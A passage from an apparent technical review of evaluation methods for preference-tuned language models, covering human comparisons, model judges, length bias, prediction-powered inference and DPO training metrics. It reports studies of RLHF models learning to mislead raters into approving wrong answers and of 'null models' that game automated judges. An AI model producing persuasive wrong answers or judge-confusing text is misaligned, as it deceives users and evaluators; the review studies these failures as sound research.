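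Lee suggests running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin. In one example, a pilot of 50 judgments gives a win rate of 56%, so the full test would need 731 judgments. But with 28 wins out of 50, the Wilson interval is 42% to 69%, so the pilot barely narrows down the margin. It is usually better to decide on the smallest gain worth having and make the test large enough to detect it.

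Lee also warns against treating an inconclusive result as evidence that two models are equal. If the true win rate is 55%, a test with 200 prompts will miss the difference about seven times in ten. The table counts only decisive prompts, so if half of all judgments are ties, the developer needs twice as many prompts.

### Several ratings of one prompt

Three ratings of each of 150 prompts make 450 judgments, but these aren't 450 independent pieces of evidence. If one answer is clearly better, all three raters will probably say so. Let $m$ be the number of ratings per prompt and $\rho$ the correlation between two ratings of the same prompt. The effective number of judgments is then

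$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If three raters each judge the same 150 prompts, the effective number of independent judgments is 450 if their ratings are unrelated, 225 if the correlation is 0.5, and 150 if the raters always agree. A developer with a fixed number of judgments therefore learns more from extra prompts than from extra ratings of the same ones, although some repeated ratings are needed to measure agreement.

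The simplest way to allow for repeated ratings is to reduce each prompt to one number. The developer can score a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, average the scores for each prompt, and calculate the standard error from the spread of those averages:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the $n$ averages.

Sencar and colleagues instead took a majority vote on each prompt. The pairs model won 126 judgments and lost 94, which would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.02 if the judgments were all independent. The test on majority votes gave 0.166, so the team called the result inconclusive.

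The majority vote may have been too cautious, because it discards a lot of information. It excluded the quarter of prompts on which the raters gave three different verdicts, as well as those on which most raters saw a tie. Agreement was so close to chance that the three ratings of a prompt were probably not strongly correlated, and averaging them would have preserved more of the evidence. Still, the test was too small. Detecting a true win rate of 57% takes about 370 decisive prompts, and the raters reached a majority of any kind on only 112. The extra preference pairs may have helped slightly, but establishing that would require a larger comparison.

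### DPO against supervised fine-tuning

For the effect of DPO itself, Abas, Daneshfar and colleagues (2026), in *TUR-DPO*, report human win rates for an SFT model and a DPO model, each against a third, stronger language model. Two raters judged 200 items in each of two domains:

| Domain | SFT win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 58.2% | 64.7% |
| Summaries | 55.9% | 60.5% |

The raters agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.63 for the SFT model and 0.66 for the DPO model. DPO did better in both domains, but with samples of this size the margin of error on each difference is nearly ten points either way, though it may be somewhat smaller if both models answered the same items. The result is mildly encouraging for DPO. Comparing the two models directly would have been a more sensitive test than comparing each with a third.

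### Raters who missed the errors

A comparison can follow every step above and still mislead if raters can't see what is wrong with an answer. The best-known warning is *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), published when developers were training small open models to copy ChatGPT. The researchers tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, then ran a blind comparison with 255 held-out prompts and 71 crowd workers. Three workers judged each prompt, with the answers in random order, and the researchers took the majority vote. The workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

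"Equal or better" is a generous measure because it counts ties in a model's favor. If two models were identical and raters declared a tie 40% of the time, each would score 70%. Even so, a draw with ChatGPT was surprising for such a small model, and targeted tests did not support the idea that the two were equally good. On a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before the tuning and 15 after, while ChatGPT scored 31. Tests of general knowledge and coding showed no gain either.

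The copies had learned ChatGPT's style. On prompts where ChatGPT answered with a list, the original model did so 13% of the time and the copy 81%. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the copy explained a machine learning method in the same layout as ChatGPT, with a confident overview and summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

The mismatch may partly reflect different prompts. The team left coding out of the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't review it reliably. The models also learned by imitation, a form of SFT, without preference pairs, so the experiment doesn't show that RLHF or DPO improves only style. The finding about the raters also applies to preference-tuned models, because people who miss errors in a fluent answer will miss them however the developer trained the model.

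### Approving more wrong answers after tuning

Preference tuning adds its own risk because it rewards the model for whatever raters approve of. Wen and colleagues set out to measure this risk in the experiment described earlier, in which people accepted more wrong answers about long passages after RLHF. In their careful human test, raters didn't know which model had written an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned twice as much for a correct verdict.

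The team found the same pattern in two other set-ups. In one, they used a reward model trained on people's verdicts about this kind of question, and raters accepted 65% of wrong answers, up from 41%. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests. Their approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points while correctness barely changed, and they accepted 48% of the wrong programs, up from 30%.

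Carelessness doesn't explain the programming result, since the students spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. Those programs were harder to read, and the faulty ones often passed the few tests that a student wrote. However, the training reward in this case was based on passing two easy tests, which the team used as a stand-in for human judgment, rather than on preference pairs.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on how far these findings apply to ordinary preference tuning in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the original code cut the passages very short during training. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward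 model could only reward answers that sounded right.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model (Llama 3.1) and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen's team replied that the restrictions were deliberate, since real raters often lack the time or information to check an answer.

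Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so its finding that people accepted more wrong answers still stands for those particular models. Whether preference tuning normally produces such models is now in doubt. The programming experiment faces a milder version of the same objection, because the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions short. The most defensible conclusion is that tuning will favour persuasive answers if neither the model nor its judge has the information needed to tell right from wrong. This can easily happen outside the laboratory, whenever people rate answers they cannot check.

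### Experts, time and specific criteria

Raters who know the subject, have enough time and work from specific criteria should catch more errors. The evidence is strongest for time and access to information. In the reading experiment, panels of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers. In the set-up that Chandna and colleagues later repeated, raters with three minutes got 48% of their verdicts on the tuned model's answers wrong. The repeat used a reward model as the judge instead of a person, and accuracy rose well above guessing only when both the model and the judge could see the full passage.

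There is less evidence about the effect of raters' expertise. Gudibande and colleagues recommended expert raters and harder prompts but didn't test either, and Wen and colleagues didn't vary the skill of their raters. The scholars in the study by Sencar and colleagues were experts with a ranked list of criteria, and they still disagreed often. The examples model's answers averaged 340 words and the plain model's averaged 152, and the scholars tended to prefer longer answers (the difference in length had a correlation of 0.36 with winning). This preference isn't necessarily a bias, because the criteria rewarded completeness, but the test can't separate useful detail from padding. The pairs model and the examples model wrote answers of almost equal length, so this problem doesn't affect the comparison between them.

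Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, wrote a separate list of criteria for each prompt and tested a model judge on a benchmark of answers whose ranking was already known. The judge scored 77.0 with the criteria alone, 80.0 when it gave only an overall rating, and 84.7 with both. If people judge similarly, a list of criteria will work best as a supplement to an overall judgment.

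A developer can also ask about different qualities separately. In the image study, raters said which picture matched the prompt better and, separately, which was better rendered. For text, a developer could ask one group which answer they prefer and have another group check the facts. The timing of ratings also matters, because a rating at the end of a chat can't show whether satisfaction drops later. Liang and colleagues designed a human study of shopping assistants to test whether customers become less satisfied once they learn how their purchase turned out.

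### Whose preferences the test samples

Careful raters can still want different things. The three scholars in the study by Sencar and colleagues judged the same answers to the same 150 prompts, and these are their separate verdicts on the pairs model and the examples model:

| Rater | Pairs model better | Examples model better | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader of team 1 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 50.0% | 29.3% |
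| Leader of team 2 | 37.3% | 24.0% | 38.0% | 0.7% |
| Leader of team 3 | 36.7% | 28.0% | 21.3% | 14.0% |

The developers would have concluded that the new preference pairs made no difference if the leader of team 1 had been the only rater, and would have announced a statistically significant improvement if the only rater had been the leader of team 2. The raters also differed greatly in how readily they failed both answers. This uncertainty comes from the choice of raters, so adding prompts would not remove it.

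Three scholars can't show how larger social groups differ, and Sencar and colleagues say that their principles don't represent the range of opinion among Muslims. The survey of 15,000 people in five countries, described earlier, is much better evidence that preferences vary widely across a population. Many comparisons use judges from only a narrow part of the population. Gudibande and colleagues, for example, recruited only workers in English-speaking countries.

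An average win rate can hide differences between groups of raters. If half of the raters prefer the tuned model 80% of the time and the other half only 40% of the time, the overall win rate is 60%, and the developer may report a modest gain for everyone even though the change made the model worse for half of them. Reporting results by group helps only if each group is large enough. In a test with 780 independent judgments, a group that supplies a tenth of them contributes 78, which is enough to detect a win rate of about 66% within the group, but a smaller gain or loss would probably go unnoticed. If a group's view matters to the claim, the developer has to calculate a sample size for that group and recruit enough of its members to meet it.

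## Model judges and automated preference benchmarks

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so a developer who trains a new version of a model every few days can't run one each time. The usual substitute is a model judge, a language model that reads two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) puts the cost of scoring one model at about $10 on AlpacaEval and $20 on Arena-Hard, two widely used benchmarks that rely on model judges.

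### From a template to a win rate

The judge's instructions are a template with slots for the prompt and the two answers. Under the template Liu and colleagues used, the judge should first consider how precisely each answer follows the instruction, then qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. It should ignore the order of the answers and reply only "Output (a)" or "Output (b)". For each prompt, a program fills in the slots and records the reply.

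AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, chosen to resemble what people typed into an early chatbot demo. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge. For each prompt, the judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities.

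Arena-Hard has 500 harder, more technical prompts and uses an older GPT-4 as its baseline. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The judge first writes its own answer, then reasons through the comparison and gives a verdict on a five-point scale. It compares each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, which makes 1,000 verdicts per model. The Bradley-Terry model then turns the verdicts into a score. According to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, version 2.0 has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges.

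A model judge's verdict often depends on the order of the answers. When Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o each pair in both orders, its two verdicts conflicted on 58% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 51% of those on Arena-Hard. Some of these pairs were probably too close to call. AlpacaEval randomizes the order, which cancels the bias on average but doesn't show how often the order decides the verdict. A developer can run both orders and count a pair as a tie if the verdict changes, as VibeCheck does. This pulls the win rate towards 50%. If the verdict changes on half of the pairs and the tuned model wins 70% of the rest, its overall win rate is 60%.

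### Taking length out of the score

Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and Dubois and colleagues showed that this preference is easy to exploit. They gave GPT-4 Turbo different instructions and compared the results with its standard answers. Its win rate was 23% when asked to be concise and 64% when asked for as much detail as possible.

Their remedy is to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a statistical model to the judge's verdicts, which in simplified notation is

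$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\!\left(q + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta}{s} + d_x\right)$$

Here $q$ is the difference in quality between the two models, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between their answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of those length differences. The constant $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts, and $d_x$ accounts for prompts that suit one model better than the other. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from further padding. After fitting the formula, they set $\Delta$ to zero and average the resulting probabilities.

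Suppose two models are equally good, $\phi$ is 1, and one model's answer is longer by one standard deviation. The judge then prefers the longer answer with probability $\sigma(0.76)$, or 68%. With the length term removed, the probability is 50%.

Length control narrowed the range of GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 23–64% to 42–52%. It also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open ones tuned with RLHF, which fits the suspicion that their developers had been getting credit for longer responses.

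AlpacaEval's length correction needs some long and some short answers from each model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out, but AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. If nearly all of a tuned model's answers are longer than the baseline's, the formula has to extrapolate to estimate how the model would do at equal length. Extra length can also be useful. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* separates the win rate into a part that reflects qualities such as correctness and a part that reflects how much information the answer contains, and length control may remove credit for the second. It is therefore best to report both the raw and length-controlled win rates, along with the average answer length.

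### Style, facts and the score

Length is only one aspect of style. Feuer and colleagues changed Arena-Hard's template so that the judge also rated completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, then compared these ratings with the overall scores of models that were mostly tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. Averaged across four judges, the correlation with the overall score was 0.999 for style, 0.88 for correctness, 0.73 for safety and 0.11 for conciseness.

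This doesn't prove that style caused the verdicts, because a judge may rate an answer's style highly after preferring it for some other reason. A second experiment tests the cause more directly. The researchers made one kind of change at a time to all the answers from their top-scoring model, which was trained with DPO, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the results.

| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
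|---|---|
| Repetitive, plain wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The comparison is a little unfair, since sarcasm affects every sentence and a factual error affects only one. But the judge strongly preferred polite answers that were wrong to sarcastic ones that were right, and most users would surely prefer the opposite. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and newer judges may be better at spotting errors.

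To see whether judges' scores reflect other kinds of progress, the team combined 19 existing benchmarks with known right answers. Together they contain 152,380 test items on world knowledge, instruction following and safety. These are the scores of three Llama-3-8B models before and after DPO:

| SFT data | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 4.3 → 12.4 | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 |
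| Magpie | 18.0 → 40.8 | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 |
| UltraChat | 9.2 → 13.8 | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 |

Arena-Hard scores rose for all three models and more than doubled for two. World knowledge fell slightly for all three. The changes in instruction following were within the margin of error, and only the Magpie model became much safer. Someone who looked only at Arena-Hard would have expected a far larger improvement than the other tests showed. All three models used the same preference pairs, so other data might give different results.

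A judge's bias towards certain styles distorts comparisons most when they are between a model before and after preference tuning, because tuning changes the model's length, tone and formatting. The bias has little effect when two models write in the same style. Training for longer or with a weaker penalty can increase the distortion. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) compares DPO with a rival method. DPO achieved the highest win rate on AlpacaEval with a very low $\beta$ of 0.01, but its average score on standard benchmarks was 1.5% lower than the rival's. On Llama-3-8B, DPO's win rate was 64.5% and the rival's was 63.4%, a difference too small to mean much with 805 prompts.

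In an extreme case, a model can score well with answers that have nothing to do with the prompts. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested "null models" that return the same fixed text whatever the user asks. Text that praised itself won less than 1% of the time, but text designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, where the best verified model had 57.5%. It scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard. A person would have rejected these answers at a glance. Honest developers won't submit such text, so the result doesn't make ordinary scores worthless, but it shows that a high score doesn't guarantee that a model has answered the questions. Someone should therefore read a sample of the answers before trusting the score.

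### Agreement with human rankings

The main argument for these benchmarks is that they rank models in roughly the same order as people do. Liu and colleagues checked this for 23 models in 2025, using Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted rankings from that April.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation at release | Rank correlation in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, raw | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.98 | 0.75 |
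| Arena-Hard, raw | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The Arena-Hard figure at release comes from LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which covers 20 leading models. The two columns aren't strictly comparable because the models and the human rankings differ. Against human rankings that don't adjust for style, Arena-Hard's correlation in 2025 was still 0.94, while length-controlled AlpacaEval's was 0.82. AlpacaEval has therefore become a much weaker guide, while Arena-Hard remains a good one. Liu and colleagues suggest that stronger models are harder to rank. AlpacaEval made some large errors, such as placing Gemma-2-9B, a small model that human voters ranked 74th, above Llama-3.1-405B, which they ranked 22nd.

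IFEval did as well as Arena-Hard without using a model judge. It uses a program to check whether a model has followed precise instructions, many of them about formatting, and its correlation with the human rankings was 0.92. Averaging a model's rank on IFEval with its rank from a GPT-4o judge that used the short template described above gave the highest correlation, 0.96. Combining a judge with an objective test is cheap and seems to help.

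However, a correlation across 23 very different models doesn't show that a judge can detect a small change in one model. Comparing human and judge preferences on such a change is more informative. In *MaPPO* (2025), which proposes an addition to DPO, people preferred the new method's answers on 59.4% of 1,000 prompts, and a GPT-4.1 judge preferred them on 52.9%. Most of this gap may arise because the human figure counts the prompts on which at least three of five raters preferred the new method. If each rater independently preferred it 55% of the time, a majority would prefer it on 59% of prompts.

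A more basic objection, made by Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, is that agreement with people is a good test only if the human judgments measure the right thing. They found that researchers who validated model judges on a well-known set of human ratings of summaries often changed the task. For example, the original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5, but one group asked its judge for a score from 1 to 3 and used a different definition. A high correlation is hard to interpret when the tasks differ.

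### Why high agreement does not prevent false positives

Suppose a developer tests a tuned model on 805 prompts and people would be evenly split between it and the old model. The judge agrees with people on 95% of prompts. On the other 5%, it always picks the tuned model because that model's answers are better formatted. Kappa is 0.9, which looks excellent. But although people see no improvement, the tuned model's win rate with the judge is 55%, which will be statistically significant in about four out of five tests of 805 prompts.

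In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used simulations to show that this is a general problem. With ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most common when agreement between the judge and people was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers often call almost perfect. The rate returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99. With yes-or-no verdicts, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

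A better judge can be more misleading, probably because random errors blur the scores and hide any bias. As those errors shrink, agreement rises, and the test becomes more likely to pick up whatever bias is left. Adding prompts also makes this more likely, as it does in any biased test.

Arawjo gives an example with 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics ($p = 0.47$). A panel of six model judges agreed fairly well with people (a kappa of 0.66 on a random sample of 30 essays per topic). But a standard test on the judges' scores showed a highly significant difference ($p = 0.00019$). On average, the judges overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. A bias of 0.15 points on a five-point scale would be very hard to notice by reading essays.

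### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

The remedy Arawjo recommends is prediction-powered inference (PPI). The judge scores every prompt, people score a small random sample, and the developer uses the sample to estimate the judge's average error. In its basic form, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (h_j - f_j)$$

The first term is the judge's average score $f$ on the $N$ prompts that only the judge scored. The second is the average difference between the human score $h$ and the judge's score on the $n$ prompts that both scored.

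For example, suppose a test has 1,100 prompts and people judge a random 100 of them. On the other 1,000, the judge prefers the tuned model 60% of the time. On the shared 100, the judge prefers it 61 times and people prefer it 54 times. Of the 15 prompts on which they disagree, only the judge prefers the tuned model on 11, and only the people do on 4. The judge's average error is seven points, so the corrected win rate is 60% − 7%, or 53%.

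The correction is itself uncertain, and the standard error has to include this:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_f^2}{N} + \frac{s_{h-f}^2}{n}}$$

where $s_f$ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores and $s_{h-f}$ is that of the differences. In the example, the standard error is about 4.1 points.

| Method | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 prompts | 60% | 57% to 63% |
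| People alone, 100 prompts | 54% | 44% to 64% |
| Judge corrected by people | 53% | 45% to 61% |

Relying on the judge alone, the developer would have announced a clear improvement. The corrected result is inconclusive, but its interval is narrower than the one from human judgments alone, so the judge still added some information.

How much it contributes depends on $\rho$, the correlation between the judge's scores and people's. A refined version of PPI gives the judge's scores more weight when they are more accurate, and the human sample is then worth

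$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\,(1 - n/N_{\text{all}})}$$

human judgments, where $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of prompts. In the example, $\rho^2$ is about 0.49, so the 100 human judgments are worth about 180. Adding more prompts for the judge could never raise this above about 200. Arawjo advises using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, and says that one below 0.2 isn't worth the trouble.

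For the student essays, the corrected test found no significant difference ($p = 0.31$). Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of essays for people to score, and the corrected test gave a false positive 5% of the time, the intended rate.

PPI works even if no one knows what causes the bias, but people must score a random sample of answers rather than the ones that look interesting. The developer also must not use that sample to improve the judge's template, because the judge would then look more accurate on those prompts than on the rest.

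Arawjo's free software, evalstats, applies the correction automatically. It reports no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items and doesn't correct a judge with fewer than 15 human labels. In the simulations, it was hardest to limit false positives without missing real differences at this size, and earlier research had found that PPI can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them. For the judge that disagrees with people on 5% of prompts, for example, there is a 60% chance that ten human labels would reveal no disagreement, and the method would then treat the judge as perfect. Even with 15 labels, a single disagreement moves the corrected win rate by almost seven points. Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model in the comparison. The software doesn't yet handle win rates as such, but the formulas above apply to them because a win rate is an average of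 ones and zeros.

### When the judge also labelled the training pairs

A model judge can also label the preference pairs used for training. If GPT-4 labels them, DPO trains the model to write what GPT-4 prefers, so a higher win rate with GPT-4 as the judge shows mainly that the model learned GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4's errors then affect both the training data and the test. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* warns of a related problem, that GPT-4 and Claude may favour models trained on their own outputs.

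Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this bias in *Preference Leakage*. They trained one copy of a small model on data from GPT-4o and another on data from Gemini 1.5, then had both GPT-4o and Gemini compare the two copies. Without bias, a copy's win rate would be the same with either judge. The leakage score is the percentage by which each copy's win rate with its own judge, the model that supplied its training data, exceeds its average across both judges. If a copy's average were 50%, a score of 10% would mean that it wins 55% of the time with its own judge and 45% with the other.

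| Link between the judge and the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the example answers for SFT | 23.6% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge labelled the preference pairs for DPO | 5.2% |

The close relatives were pairs such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, and the distant ones were pairs such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The figure for DPO is fairly low. It means that a model with a true win rate of 50% might appear to have 52.6%, which could explain a small gain but not a win rate of 70%. The experiment on DPO used only one small model and two judges, so the bias could easily be larger or smaller elsewhere. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 supplied the SFT data and did the judging, there was almost no leakage.

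Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges couldn't reliably recognise answers from the models trained on their data, but a simple classifier could tell three such models apart 82% of the time. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) describes a likely example in preference tuning. A model trained on pairs labelled by GPT-4o wrote answers about 200 characters longer than a model trained on pairs labelled by a simple rule, probably because GPT-4o preferred longer answers. A judge with the same preference would have rewarded the extra length, but AlpacaEval's length control seems to have penalised it.

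The same problem may affect the results of Feuer and colleagues. Their DPO stage used UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and Arena-Hard's judge was also a version of GPT-4. Part of the jump in Arena-Hard scores could therefore come from the shared judge rather than a general preference for style.

Using the same judge for training and evaluation is still common. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) lists the same reward models and judges for labelling pairs and for estimating win rates. *RLearner-LLM* (2026) acknowledges a "circular-evaluation risk" because the model that scored its training pairs also produced one of its main results, although GPT-4o-mini provided a separate check. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a calibrated judge labelled the training pairs for a very small model. After DPO, the model won 18 of 24 held-out comparisons,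 lost 2 and tied 4. It had also stopped repeating itself, which was the fault the judges had mentioned most. That is a real improvement that anyone can verify, but the win rate is less convincing unless the judge that scored the comparisons was unrelated to the one that labelled the pairs.

A simple check for favouritism is to save the answers and have judges from other companies rescore them. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) did this for a method that improves prompts instead of training the model. Llama 3.3 had guided the process and scored the results, and the method kept its lead when judges from other families scored the same answers. This is good evidence against favouritism, but it can't rule out biases that all the judges share, such as a preference for length or confident formatting.

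PPI can also correct for shared biases, because it compares the judge's verdicts directly with people's. But it can only align the judge's verdicts with those of the people who supplied the labels. If those people miss factual errors in a fluent answer, as the crowd workers who rated the ChatGPT imitations did, the corrected win rate won't account for the errors either.

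## Loss, accuracy and drift during training

Comparisons by people and judging by models both require fresh answers from the tuned model, which take time and money to collect and judge. Without this extra work, the training software reports every few steps how well the model fits its preference pairs. These figures improve steadily in a successful run, and developers should watch them to check that training is running as intended. But they are a surprisingly poor guide to whether people will prefer the model's answers.

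### Four quantities and two pairs

DPO's training figures all come from the probabilities that the tuned model and the reference model give to the two answers in each pair. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- The reward margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's.
- The loss is $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, averaged over the pairs. Every margin is zero when training starts, so the loss starts at 0.69.
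- Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a margin above zero.
- Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the tuned model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

Reward accuracy measures how the model has changed since training began, while ranking accuracy measures its current state. The "accuracy" in a report on a DPO run is usually reward accuracy.

Two invented pairs show how far these quantities can come apart. The probability of a whole answer is tiny, so it is easier to work with its logarithm. A 50-token answer in which each token had a 37% chance, for example, has a log-probability of about −50. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures are:

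| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the chosen answer | −50 → −49 | −50 → −52 |
| Log-probability of the rejected answer | −40 → −42 | −48 → −60 |
| Implicit reward, chosen answer | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Implicit reward, rejected answer | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Reward margin | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Loss | 0.69 → 0.55 | 0.69 → 0.31 |
| Counts towards reward accuracy | Yes | Yes |
| Counts towards ranking accuracy | No | Yes |

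In pair A, both answers have moved in the right direction, and the pair counts as a success for reward accuracy. But the rejected answer is still $e^7$ (about 1,100) times as likely as the chosen one.

The model is now only about a seventh as likely to write pair B's chosen answer as it was before, even though the pair looks much better in the training log because its loss has more than halved. Both answers in the pair have lost probability, so other answers must have gained it, and the log doesn't show which.

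### Why so many pairs stay in the wrong order

Pair A is typical of real models. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* tested preference-tuned models such as Llama 2 Chat and Zephyr on samples of 1,000 comparisons from common datasets. Most had a ranking accuracy below 60%, while random guessing would give 50%.

Length explains part of this. Each extra token lowers an answer's probability, and the chosen answer is usually the longer one. Averaging the log-probability over the tokens removes this handicap, although nobody can sample from a model using such averages, so the corrected figure says less about what the model will write. These are the results on one dataset, AlpacaFarm, next to the accuracy that perfect training would have achieved:

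| Model | Per token | Ideal | Whole answer | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tülu-2-DPO-7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

The gap between the real and the ideal figure ranges from 19 to 59 percentage points. The ideal comes from a formula for what DPO or RLHF would produce if the optimisation were perfect and the developer knew the true share $\alpha$ of people who prefer the chosen answer:

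$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w)}{\pi^*(y_l)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the perfectly trained model. In pair A, the reference model gives the rejected answer about 22,000 times the probability of the chosen one. If 80% of people prefer the chosen answer and $\beta$ is 0.1, perfect training multiplies the odds in favor of the chosen answer by $4^{10}$, or about a million, which is enough to reverse the order. If only 60% prefer it, the factor is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, and the rejected answer remains more likely. Even an ideal model would therefore rank some pairs wrongly, because DPO is designed to keep it close to the reference model.

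The ideal figures are probably too high. A handful of raters is too few to determine the true $\alpha$, and the calculation treats a unanimous vote as near-certainty, which pushes the ideal towards 100%. But this can hardly explain a gap of 50 points.

The larger cause is that training stops long before it reaches the ideal. The same paper shows that DPO ranks a pair correctly only once the pair's loss falls to

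$$-\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

where $c$ is the rejected answer's lead in log-probability under the reference model. For pair B, $c$ is 2 and the threshold is 0.60, so a loss of 0.31 is low enough. For pair A, $c$ is 10 and the threshold is 0.31, so its loss of 0.55 is not. If the rejected answer started with a lead of 50, the loss would have to fall below 0.007. An average loss therefore says little about how many pairs are in the right order.

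The researchers trained three models (GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B) on human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. In the Pythia run, the loss fell steadily, but mostly because the margin grew on pairs that the reference model already ranked correctly. By the time the loss on held-out pairs was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked incorrectly.

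Low ranking accuracy doesn't prove that a model is bad, and the paper advises against using the metric to measure quality. Many answers in a preference dataset come from other models, and how the tuned model ranks two answers it would almost never write has little effect on users.

To check whether better ranking goes with better answers, the researchers had GPT-4 judge 500 of the Pythia model's own answers at several points in a single pass through the data. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model's weights were still close to their starting point. Further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that stage, so the usual sign of overfitting, a rising test loss, was missing.

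The win rates come from one model, one dataset and prompts that were also in the training set, so the result has clear limits. It is still a useful counterexample because every training figure supported the wrong conclusion.

### The rise and fall of the win rate

A larger experiment found the same pattern across many runs. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied DPO, which Rafailov had helped to invent, alongside two close relatives. All three train directly on preference pairs, and differ only in how they turn the reward margin $m$ into a loss:

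| Method | Loss for one pair | Effect of a very large margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(m)$ | The loss keeps falling, ever more slowly |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\, 1-m)$ | The loss stays at zero once the margin reaches 1 |
| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | The loss rises again once the margin passes 1 |

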